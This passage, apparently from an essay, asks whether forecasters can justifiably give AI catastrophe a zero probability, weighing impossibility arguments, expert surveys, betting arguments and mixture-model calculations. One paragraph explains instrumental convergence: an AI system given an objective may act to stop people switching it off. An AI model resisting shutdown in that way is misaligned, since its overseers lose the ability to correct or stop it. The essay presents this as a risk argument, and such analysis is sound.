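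To prove this, van Rooij and colleagues use another problem. Someone supplies examples labelled yes or no, and guarantees that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to tell which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this is intractable, in the sense that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it several times on the labelled examples and test the resulting programs on new ones. Whether the best program beat chance would show whether a perfect one exists. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem, so no such method can exist.

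Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the examples in this proof need not have anything to do with people. The proof rules out a method that could learn from every set of examples that a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is one source of examples, and it is highly structured. Records of people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Computer scientists have long known that some patterns are too hard to learn, but a proof that human behaviour is among them would have to use some fact about human behaviour.

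Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. Every step of the proof still works, so learning to label those photographs should also be intractable, but a neural network did it in 2012. The same proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from light ones.

A defender of the theorem could answer that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is as hard to learn as anything. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms, and adds that learning might become easier if the data included what they wrote down along the way. He claims to have shown only that nobody has proved AGI impossible. His objection seems decisive on that point, because the proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones, so it can't be a guide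 to what machines can learn.

Even a sound version of the theorem would not rule out building AGI in other ways. Engineers might copy a brain from a detailed scan, or let a system learn by trial and error which of its plans succeed. Neither method relies on samples of human behaviour, and the trial-and-error system need not resemble a person. Suppose Ben is certain that learning from human behaviour cannot produce AGI, but thinks there is a 10% chance that some other method will produce it this century, and a 20% chance that AGI, if built, would cause a catastrophe. His forecast of such a catastrophe should be 2% rather than 0%.

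Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human-like AI is possible in principle but call it "astronomically unlikely" in the next few decades, so they don't assign it zero probability either. Their near-zero forecast is only for human-like AI, and a machine that behaves quite unlike a person may still be able to harm people.

### The system cannot have aims of its own

Some people expect AI to become very capable but remain a tool. They argue that a catastrophe requires a machine with goals its users do not share. In their view, machines have no goals and only carry out instructions, so people will stay in control and can switch off a misbehaving system. In Field's survey, 37% of respondents agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives", and 35% agreed that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly. Respondents who agreed with one statement tended to agree with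 the other, and to think that people overstate catastrophic risks.

Landgrebe and Smith hold a strong version of this view. The philosopher Jonathan Simon suggested that computers might outperform people at power-seeking tasks, whatever the theoretical limits on their intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith replied that seeking power requires a will and that a computer can never have one.

But a system can pursue a goal without wanting anything. A chess program plays to win, though it has no desire to. A system given an objective may also act to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't achieve much once it is off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Defenders of the tool view can reply that designers will build systems to accept being switched off.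 Designers may do so, but this is a prediction about how well they will do their work, so it supports a low probability rather than zero.

The theory implies zero probability only for an AI system developing a harmful aim that nobody gave it. Terrorists could still use a tool to design a pathogen, and well-meaning people could still give a powerful system badly chosen instructions. Many of Field's respondents seem to accept this. Thirty-seven percent agreed that future AIs will be tools, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% agreed with both statements if everyone rated both.

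### Machines cannot be conscious

On other theories, consciousness depends on something that computers lack, such as living tissue or a special physical process, so no computer will ever feel anything. Penrose holds one of these theories. He infers from his Gödel argument that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers asks why quantum processes in microtubules should produce experience any more than computation does, and concludes that Penrose has replaced one mystery with another. Klein doubts that quantum effects could influence nerve cells in anything as warm and floppy as a brain. Penrose hopes that the particular properties of microtubules will overcome this difficulty.

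If a theory of this kind is true, the probability that a computer has experiences is zero. On the common view that only a being with experiences can be well or badly off, there is also no chance that people will make an AI system suffer. But the theory does not settle whether AI systems can harm us. If no AI system can be conscious, the probability of an AI catastrophe is the probability that unconscious machines will cause one, which a theory of consciousness does not give. To reach 0%, Ben would also have to assume that only conscious things can cause catastrophes, but the smallpox virus has caused them without being conscious.

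AI experts appear to treat the moral status of AI and its catastrophic risk as separate issues. In Field's survey, 57% agreed that some present or future AIs may be "moral patients", meaning beings whose welfare we should care about, and 21% disagreed. Their answers correlated very little with their other beliefs about AI, including those about catastrophic risk.

### The order of the world rules catastrophe out

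A religious forecaster may accept that AGI will exist and could be dangerous, but still believe that humanity cannot go extinct because God will not allow it. This view assumes that God governs history and has promised or planned a future that extinction would cut short. In Genesis, for example, God promises after the flood never again to destroy every living thing as he has just done.

This promise is about what God will do, and it may not cover what people do to themselves. Believers also have to explain why God permitted plagues and wars that killed millions. They can answer that humanity survived them all, which is consistent with a guarantee of survival. This is a good answer, but it shows how little the guarantee covers. The guarantee implies zero probability of human extinction, at least before the end that God intends. It does not exclude AGI, an AI disaster that kills nine people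 in ten, or the permanent loss of human control over the future, which ESPAI's extinction question also covers. A believer may also think that God keeps the promise partly through human precautions, in which case the zero probability is no reason to do without them.

Religious belief can also rule out advanced AI itself. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing discussed the view that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to machines. He objected that this restricts God's power, since an omnipotent God could give a machine a soul. Someone who replies that God could do so but never will needs a reason to be sure of God's intentions. Like Lucas's argument, the view that thinking requires a soul still allows for soulless machines that do most of what people do.

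### How many people hold such theories

In 2006 the AI@50 conference at Dartmouth College brought together many prominent AI researchers, including every living participant in the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results for a question in an audience poll about the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 50 (41%) chose "never", and another 50 chose "more than 50 years".

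The word "every" probably accounts for many of those "never" answers. Anyone who agreed with Lucas, or who counted feelings as part of intelligence and thought machines couldn't have them, had to choose "never" however capable they expected machines to become. The organisers also asked that day when we would understand the brain's basic operations, and its architecture, well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. "Never" received 21% for basic operations and 14% for architecture.

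Müller and Bostrom's own survey contains a clearer warning about taking such answers at face value. They defined HLMI as machine intelligence able to do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person would, and asked which research approaches might contribute the most to it. From the list of options, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim". That sounds like an impossibility theory. But the next question asked for the years by which the probability of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, with a box for "never":

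| Probability of HLMI | People who ticked "never" | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 7 | 4.1% |
| 90% | 28 | 16.5% |

Somebody who thinks HLMI is impossible should tick "never" in all three rows, and at most two people did. The other 28 or so who had chosen "no method" either skipped the question or gave a year by which HLMI would have a 10% chance of existing. They may have meant that no single approach on the list would be enough, or they may have been protesting against the list. At least 26 people ticked "never" for 90% but not for 10%, so they put the probability that HLMI would ever arrive somewhere between 10% and 90%.

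Field's more recent figures don't show how many experts think AGI is impossible. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and 42% of his respondents agreed that it is too far away to be worth worrying about, which is a belief about timing. Only 27% agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, but the others may have been undecided or have expected a new paradigm to succeed.

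According to Field, experts disagree because they picture AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent, and much of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Of his respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Among those who knew the concept well or fairly well, 29% believed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. That difference could also arise because people who already worry about AI read more about it. Respondents' views hardly changed after they read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology. This counts somewhat against Field's explanation, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test. His sample was small, and only about 10% of those invited took part.

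Well-known sceptics often state a tiny probability that others report as zero. Field writes that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, believes the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is "effectively zero", but he lists his source, a 2023 post by LeCun, as "P(doom) < 1%". The difference matters when forecasts are pooled using the geometric mean of odds. If 99 people answer 10% and LeCun answers 0.5%, the pooled forecast is 9.7%, but if his answer is recorded as 0%, the pooled forecast is 0%. An earlier example is the AI researcher Donald Michie's poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s. Müller and Bostrom quote his finding that about half of those who answered a question on an eventual machine takeover regarded the risk as "negligible", a word people normally use for both small and nonexistent risks.

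Smith, who wrote *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* with Landgrebe, makes a weaker claim than its title. In *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), the University at Buffalo's press office announced that AI would not surpass human intelligence, "not ever". But Smith told the press office that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, and that he and Landgrebe did not expect one soon. This is a reason to expect a very long wait, and perhaps to give a probability of one in a million, but not zero, because it identifies a way the theory could turn out to be wrong.

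## Whether such a theory may be treated as certain

Ben may have a good reason to believe that AGI is impossible, but that isn't enough to justify a forecast of exactly 0%. If the theory is his only ground for optimism, that forecast requires him to give the theory a probability of 1. Cromwell's rule is to avoid assigning that probability to claims about the world. The usual reason is that no evidence could then change his mind, but Ben may not care, since he doesn't expect any such evidence. Another argument for the rule concerns the bets he should accept today.

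### Bets that can lose but cannot win

Suppose Ben gives a probability of zero to AGI arriving by 2100. To him, a ticket that pays £100 if AGI arrives by then is worth nothing, so he should be willing to sell one for £0. If he does, he gains nothing if AGI doesn't arrive by 2100 and owes £100 if it does. Refusing to sell would never leave him worse off and might leave him better off.

*The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) calls this an "almost-Dutch Book". A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and philosophers use it to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Ben's loss is not certain, but he has no chance of a gain.

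Abner Shimony and John Kemeny turned this idea into a theorem in the 1950s. Betting prices are "strictly coherent" if any set of bets that could lose money at those prices could also make money. *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events* (Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna, 2018) credits Shimony with proving that strictly coherent prices give zero only to contradictions, and Kemeny with proving the converse. The theorem covers a finite set of events and requires a price for every combination of them. The paper extends the result to someone who has priced only some of the events. De Finetti, who based his theory of probability on avoiding certain loss, was not persuaded that people must also avoid bets like Ben's.

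A forecaster's answers can imply a zero probability even if he never states one. Suppose Ben gives a 50% chance to AGI arriving this century and a 50% chance to AGI arriving this century and doing no serious harm. Together, these answers imply a 0% chance of AGI that does serious harm. At his prices, he would sell a £10 ticket on AGI for £5 and buy a £10 ticket on harmless AGI for £5. He would break even if AGI never arrived or turned out harmless, but lose £10 if it did serious harm. An analyst looking for zeros in a survey should therefore also compare the answers to related questions.

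Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, objects to the betting argument's assumption that Ben must regard a bet as fair when its price exactly equals its expected value. Easwaran assumes only that a bet is worth selling above that price and worth buying below it. At exactly that price, something else can break the tie, such as the seller having a chance of losing and none of winning. Ben could therefore assign a probability of zero and still refuse to give the ticket away. The ordinary Dutch book argument still works under this weaker assumption, because a certain loss remains certain if the prices move very slightly in the bettor's favour.

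This objection seems right, but it doesn't help Ben much. Even on Easwaran's weaker assumption, someone whose probability is zero should gladly sell the £100 ticket for a penny. If Ben hesitates, and not just because he dislikes gambling, his probability is probably above 1 in 10,000. The stakes in this test should stay modest. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that anyone with a probability of 1 should accept a penny for a bet in which they are tortured if they are wrong. Easwaran replies that this argument would count equally against probabilities slightly below 1, and that people don't judge enormous losses by expected value alone.

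### Confident claims of impossibility that failed

Ben might pass the penny test and still be overconfident. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars, but about thirty years later astronomers were identifying elements from starlight.

An example from physics is closer to the AI theories because it involved a theorem. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists took to show that no deeper theory, with "hidden variables" that fix the result of each measurement, could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. The philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that one of its assumptions was unjustified, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that did reproduce them. The problem was in the step from von Neumann's theorem to the physical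 world, not in his algebra. Critics attack the same step in the arguments from Gödel's theorem and from the difficulty of learning.

Stories like these show that well-informed people can be wrong about what is impossible, but not how often. People remember the failures because they are surprising, but other claims of impossibility have held up. Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine, and Ferdinand von Lindemann's 1882 proof that one can't square the circle with ruler and compass still stands. To estimate an error rate, someone would have to collect confident claims of impossibility without first knowing how they turned out. Without such a list, the record supports a probability above zero that Ben is wrong, but no specific value.

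### Possible events with a probability of zero

The betting argument relies on the principle that a rational person gives anything possible a probability above zero, which philosophers call "regularity". The main objection comes from infinite sets of outcomes. Easwaran imagines a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, and asks for the probability that its centre hits the line dividing the board exactly in half. A strip around the line that covers a thousandth of the board has a probability of 1/1,000, so the line's probability must be lower than that. The same holds for a millionth and every other fraction, so the line's probability is below any positive number, yet the dart could hit it. Similarly, the chance that a fair coin lands heads on every one of infinitely many tosses is below any positive number.

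David Lewis and Brian Skyrms defended regularity by allowing infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Williamson replied in 2007 with an argument about the coin. Let *x* be the probability that every toss lands heads. The first toss lands heads with probability one half. The remaining tosses are also an infinite series of fair tosses, so the probability that they all land heads should be *x* as well. Then *x* = *x*/2, and the only solution is zero, even if infinitesimals are allowed. Howson (2019) argues in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument* that this fails. The step most open to dispute is the assumption that both series have the same probability of landing all heads, since one is the other with an extra toss.

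In his slides *Staying Regular?*, Alan Hájek describes the dispute as an arms race. Defenders of regularity add more numbers to the scale of probabilities, and opponents respond with a larger set of possible outcomes. He cites a proof by Alexander Pruss that opponents can always win, because regularity fails whenever there are more outcomes than available probabilities. According to Mancosu and Massas, newer theories of infinitesimal probability have revived the defence. Easwaran thinks that infinitesimals represent distinctions that nobody's beliefs contain. He prefers to assign some possible events zero probability and to record separately which events are possible.

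On this view, an event with zero probability can still be possible, and a bet on it can still be worth having. Hájek considers a free ticket that pays a million dollars if a dart lands on one exact point. Its expected value is zero, but he would rather have it than nothing, and he concludes that the usual theory of rational choice needs revising. Easwaran adds that a claim with zero probability can later get a positive probability if the evidence itself had zero probability beforehand. For instance, someone who learns that the dart hit the central line can give a positive probability to its having hit the upper half of that line.

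None of this justifies a zero in an AI survey. The evidence that might change Ben's mind, such as a machine doing a job he thought it never could, differs from the exact landing point of a dart. Either that evidence had a positive probability in advance, or Ben needs another reason for having given it none. A survey also asks about a few outcomes rather than infinitely many. Even a question about arrival dates can use years or decades, each of which can have a positive probability.

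### David Kinney's coins

The philosopher David Kinney argues in his post *Longtermism and Computational Complexity* that, even with only a few possible outcomes, people may be unable to work out whether an AI catastrophe has any chance of happening. He represents a theory as a network of claims in which the probability of each depends on certain others. Cooper proved in 1990 that deciding whether a given claim in such a network has a probability above zero is "NP-hard", so most computer scientists would expect no fast method to work for every network.

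Approximation doesn't remove the difficulty. With the sampling methods Kinney discusses, halving the margin of error quadruples the computing time. If one minute of computing gives an estimate to within five percentage points, an estimate to within a hundredth of a percentage point takes about 174 days. For rare catastrophes, even that estimate may be too coarse to distinguish a small risk from none.

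A commenter objected that forecasters don't use networks this complicated, because they would never get an answer. Kinney replied that someone may state a positive probability without noticing that it conflicts with their other beliefs. Another comment compared extinction from AI with an election. A candidate's exact position at ten o'clock on election night has infinitely many possible values, but the question is only who wins, and it would be absurd to give either candidate zero probability of winning. Likewise, AI either will or won't have caused extinction by 2100.

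Kinney answered with the example of infinitely many fair coin tosses. Their outcomes can also be sorted into two groups, those with finitely many heads and those with infinitely many. Getting finitely many heads is logically possible but has zero probability. Sorting outcomes into two groups therefore doesn't guarantee that both have a positive probability. He also said that we understand how votes produce an election winner but have no comparable understanding of AGI.

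Kinney is right about the coins, but he gets a probability of zero for finitely many heads by assuming that the coins are fair. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that every coin has tails on both sides, the probability of finitely many heads is at least one in a million, because two-tailed coins never land heads. Kinney can stipulate that his coins are fair, but nobody can do the same for the truth of Ben's theory of machines. If we understand AGI less well than elections, we have less reason to be sure of such a theory.

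Kinney doesn't say that the risk is zero, only that we may not be able to tell whether it is. One commenter thought this was enough to rule out a forecast of 0%, since a person who is unsure whether the right probability is zero would average the possibilities. Someone evenly split between 0% and 10%, for example, would say 5%. Kinney accepts that such an average is always positive, but worries that it may contradict the person's other beliefs, which could imply zero without the person knowing it. He also fears that giving every conceivable catastrophe a positive probability would lead people to spend more and more on increasingly unlikely ones. That is a reason to be careful about acting on tiny probabilities, but it has no bearing on whether they are zero.

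### If the theory is true, perhaps it has to be true

Kinney's worry is most serious for a claim such as "no machine can think". If this is true, it may be true in the way that there is no largest prime number, and not just because engineers haven't found the right design. Under the axioms of probability in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, every logical truth has a probability of 1. A perfect reasoner would therefore give the claim a probability of 1 if logic alone proves it and 0 if logic refutes it, so Ben would be wrong to say 99% in either case.

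But some necessary truths are not truths of logic. Many philosophers think that water has to be H₂O, since nothing else would be water, but chemists had to discover this, and before they did, even a perfect logician had no grounds for being certain of it. If thinking requires living tissue, that may be a necessary truth of the same kind, in which case Ben can't establish by logic alone that he is right.

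Regularity's requirements depend on what "possible" means. Hájek rejects the version that covers everything logically possible, because "Clinton is the number 17" is consistent with formal logic but deserves probability zero. He also rejects the version that covers every way the world could have been. There could have been no thinking beings, but nobody thinking about that possibility needs to give it a positive probability. The most plausible version covers what he calls live possibilities, roughly those a person isn't certain are false, though he rejects this one too because of darts and similar cases. If a thinking machine is impossible in some deep sense, but Ben isn't sure of that, it is still a live possibility for him.

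Ian Hacking allowed for this kind of doubt in his 1967 paper "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability". Roughly, he counted a claim as possible for a person until that person knows it is false, and he required certainty about a logical truth only from people who know it is a logical truth.

Suppose Ana wants to estimate the probability that 8,051 is prime. About one in nine numbers of that size is, so she might start at 11%. She then notices that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises her probability to about 42%. Finally, she tries 83 and finds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, so her probability drops to zero. Both of her earlier answers were irrational by the standard of a perfect reasoner, since a bet on 8,051 being prime was bound to lose, but they were sensible by Hacking's standard, because she couldn't yet rule out winning.

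*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows that a computer can handle such doubts systematically. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the results of long computations, and refines these probabilities over time. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), describes the probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 50% is a price of 50 cents. The prices are good enough if, roughly, no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits. They don't have to match what a perfect reasoner would already know.

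Kinney admires this work but points out that it allows zeros too. A zero that is inconsistent with someone's other beliefs still passes the test if no trader can find the inconsistency fast enough to exploit it. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a trader could buy shares for nothing and profit as soon as the price rose. That is a good argument against keeping a price at zero and raising it later, but the test rules out only unlimited profits over time, so a price can still be bad on any particular day. Logical induction therefore supports Ben in being unsure about a logical claim, but it does not determine what probability he should give it now.

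It also weakens Kinney's worry about hidden contradictions. Everyone who reasons about hard questions probably has some. Ben can correct the ones he finds, but he can't remove the rest by choosing zero, because his other beliefs may just as well imply a positive probability.

### The chance that a published proof is wrong

Suppose Ben's theory rests on a theorem with a published 100-page proof. If the proof is sound, the theorem is a logical truth, and a perfect reasoner would assign it probability 1. But Ben hasn't checked every line, and neither has anyone he knows. The figures below are illustrative assumptions.

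Suppose each page of a 100-page proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 pages are sound is 0.999 to the power of 100, or 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of an error. Two referees read the proof and approve it. If each has a 50% chance of noticing an error, both will miss it a quarter of the time, so their approval multiplies the odds of an error by 0.25. Ten years pass without anyone reporting a problem. If other readers had an 80% chance of finding an error in that time, their silence multiplies the odds by a further 0.2.

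| Stage | Odds of a serious error | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Author finishes the proof | 0.105 | 9.5% |
| Two referees approve it | 0.026 | 2.6% |
| Ten years pass without a reported error | 0.005 | 0.5% |

The referees may have trusted the same doubtful passage. If the second referee misses every error that the first misses, the final figure doubles to about 1%. But an error in a proof doesn't make the theorem false. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was wrong, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

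A line-by-line computer check would remove nearly all of this doubt. It wouldn't show that the theorem applies to real machines, which is a separate and usually less certain premise. If Ben gives that premise 95%, the chance that his argument is sound is 0.995 × 0.95, or about 94.5%. Even if he were certain that the proof was correct, the chance would be only 95%, so most of his doubt should be about the premise.

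### Ben's zero and the analyst's estimate

Ben can reasonably assign zero probability to a machine whose definition he knows is contradictory. Assigning zero to the events in surveys also requires at least one claim about the world, and his forecast should include the chance that this claim is wrong. If he has thought about this and would still sell the £100 ticket for a penny, zero is his honest answer, and he should give it along with the theory behind it.

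The analyst who receives this answer doesn't have to share Ben's certainty and give the theory a probability of 1. By Hacking's standard, different things can be possible for two reasonable people. Ben may believe he has ruled out AGI, while the analyst has read the same proof, isn't convinced that it applies to real machines, and gives the theory a probability of 60%. Ben's confidence is still some evidence that the theory is right, particularly if he knows the subject well.

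An analyst summarizing what forecasters believe should report Ben's 0% unchanged, because altering it would misreport him. But an estimate of the risk itself is the analyst's own claim, and Ben's theory justifies putting it at zero only if the analyst is also certain that the theory is true.

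## Giving an impossibility theory a weight in a mixture

Suppose the analyst who gives Ben's theory a probability of 60% thinks the risk of catastrophe would be 10% if the theory were false. By the law of total probability, the analyst's own estimate is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10%, or 4%.

A simple mixture model averages the predictions of several theories, weighting each by the probability that the theory is true. Let *w* be the weight on the impossibility theory and *r* the risk if that theory is false. The impossibility theory contributes *w* × 0, so the estimate is (1 − *w*)*r*.

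| Weight on the impossibility theory (*w*) | Estimate if *r* is 10% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% |

Giving the theory substantial weight lowers the risk estimate less than people might expect. An analyst who assigns a 50% probability to AGI being impossible still ends up with half the original risk estimate.

Suppose the analyst puts 99% on the impossibility theory and 1% on a theory that gives catastrophe a 50% chance. The estimate is 0.01 × 50%, or 0.5%, which neither theory predicts. All of it comes from the second theory, so raising that theory's weight to 2% would double the estimate. A critic can fairly object that nobody measured the 1%, and that a sceptic who concedes "at least 1%" out of politeness has accepted a substantial risk without hearing any evidence for it. These are good reasons to demand an argument for the 1%, but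 they don't justify replacing it with zero, because nobody measured that weight either.

In the formula, *r* is the risk if the theory is false, which is often different from a forecaster's headline figure. Suppose Ana's 10% already allows for a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. Multiplying it by 0.8 would count that doubt twice and give 8%. Her *r* is 10%/0.8, or 12.5%, so her estimate should stay at 10%.

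The formula also holds only if the theory rules out the whole catastrophe. Ben's theory might exclude AGI but leave a 0.5% chance that terrorists cause a catastrophe with weaker systems. With *w* at 20% and *r* at 10%, the estimate would then be 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 10%, or 8.1%.

### When the doubt is about an argument

Risk assessments usually present an argument that something can't happen, or almost can't. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the resulting probability holds only if the argument is sound. They write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound:

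P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not-*A*) × P(not-*A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had called the catastrophe impossible, the first case would add zero and the estimate would still be one in a million.

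Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A collider might, for instance, create "strange matter", which would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. An influential 1999 analysis put the chance of this below two in a billion per year of running the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its reasoning. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

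The argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived billions of years of similar natural collisions, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

So an argument can be unsound and its conclusion still true. The previous section gave Ben's argument a 94.5% chance of being sound, but AGI might be impossible even if his argument fails. Suppose that in that case there is a 30% chance that AGI is impossible for some other reason, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if AGI is possible. The risk if his argument fails is then 0.7 × 10%, or 7%, and the total risk is 0.055 × 7%, or about 0.39%. The mixture formula gives the same answer with *w* at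 96.15%, which is 94.5% plus 30% of the remaining 5.5%.

To estimate P(*A*), Ord and colleagues split an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, since nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction in one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. In Ben's argument, the proof corresponds to the calculations, and the claim that the theorem applies to real machines corresponds to the model.

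Doubt about an argument can often lower a forecast of 40% as easily as raise it, but it can barely lower an estimate of one in a billion, because a probability can't fall below zero. *Probing the Improbable* argues that this reasoning doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that they won't end the world. Without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. The paper also applies its reasoning to itself. If there is a 90% chance that readers should take the one-in-a-billion report at face value, and a 10% chance that they should revise it to one in a million, their estimate should be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

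Further arguments can reduce the remaining doubt if they don't share weaknesses. A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes the collider made would decay. Any that didn't decay would probably be unable to shed their electric charge. If they could shed it, black holes from natural collisions would already have destroyed dense stars. If two independent arguments against AGI each had a 60% chance of being sound, there would be only a 16% chance that both fail. The arguments by Lucas and Penrose aren't independent, because both fail if people don't know that their own reasoning is free of contradictions.

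*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to courts judging dangerous experiments. It mentions that Michelangelo Mangano, an author of the 2008 study, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A court can learn little from such a number because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is much larger.

The method's main weakness is P(*X* given not-*A*), which Ord and colleagues call the most difficult part to estimate. Their final estimate of one in a million is directly proportional to this term, and they chose its value of 1 in 1,000 for illustration. The method shows convincingly that an estimate of zero is too low, but it leaves the size of the correction largely to judgement.

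### Choosing the weight

Without an unbiased record of past impossibility claims, the analyst has to use substitutes, such as the rate at which journals retract papers. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals in which the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but would have been between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. It suggests that nobody should be more than about 99.9% sure of a single published argument. For a philosophical argument that many specialists reject, the limit should be far lower.

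The record of technological successes helps little in deciding how much weight to give an impossibility theory. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, an appendix to a forecasting report discussed below, lists achievements such as the atom bomb, powered flight and the discovery of how DNA works. They took 78 years on average. The appendix acknowledges that it chose them because they succeeded, and it therefore divides its cautious estimate of the yearly chance of AGI by three. A project with an impossible goal could never have made the list, so the list gives some evidence about how long possible projects take but very little about how many projects are possible. The human brain is better evidence that general intelligence can exist in a physical system, although, as the appendix notes, this leaves open whether a non-biological system can have it.

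The analyst also can't weight Ben's theory by his past accuracy about AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that nobody can judge how accurately forecasters have predicted AGI's arrival, because it hasn't arrived. They cite a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Accuracy on short-term questions might carry over to AGI, but nobody has been able to check.

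Expert surveys suggest a wide range of weights, mainly because they ask about different events. At the AI@50 conference, 41% said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, about 1% said the chance of machines doing most human jobs would never reach 10%. The second question is more relevant to catastrophe, so a weight near 1% has more support than one near 41%. But people who think AGI is impossible may be less likely to go into AI research. Counting only committed believers also leaves out everyone who gives the theory a modest chance. Both are reasons to choose a weight somewhat above 1%.

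It is more honest to give the theory a range of weights than a single one. With *r* at 10%, values of *w* from 5% to 35% give estimates from 9.5% down to 6.5%. Someone who finds the two ends equally plausible can use the midpoint, 20%. The formula is linear, so this gives 8%, the same as averaging the two estimates. Varying *r* over a typical range changes the estimate much more. With *w* fixed at 20%, values of *r* from 3% to 30% give estimates from 2.4% to 24%, so it is usually better to spend time on *r*. The exception is an analyst who is nearly convinced by the theory, since raising *w* from 99% to 99.9% cuts the estimate to a tenth.

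### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) shows the effect of such a weight in a forecast of when AGI would arrive, made for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who has learned only how much effort went into the field and that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

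Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, treating each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If every possible value of that chance is equally likely beforehand, the probability of success in the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2). Sixty-four failures give 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the next 16 years, up to 2036. But the rule also implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year, which Davidson finds absurd. He lowers this first-year chance to 1/300 in his central case, so the chance for the next year after *n* failures becomes 1/(300 + *n*).

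With this figure, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 299/363, or 82%. After those failures, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%. Next, Davidson tries giving an initial weight of 20% to AGI being impossible, in which case 64 failures were certain. By Bayes' rule, the weight rises to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.82), or 23%, and the forecast for 2036 falls to 77% of 4.2%, or 3.2%. He repeats this for other starting figures:

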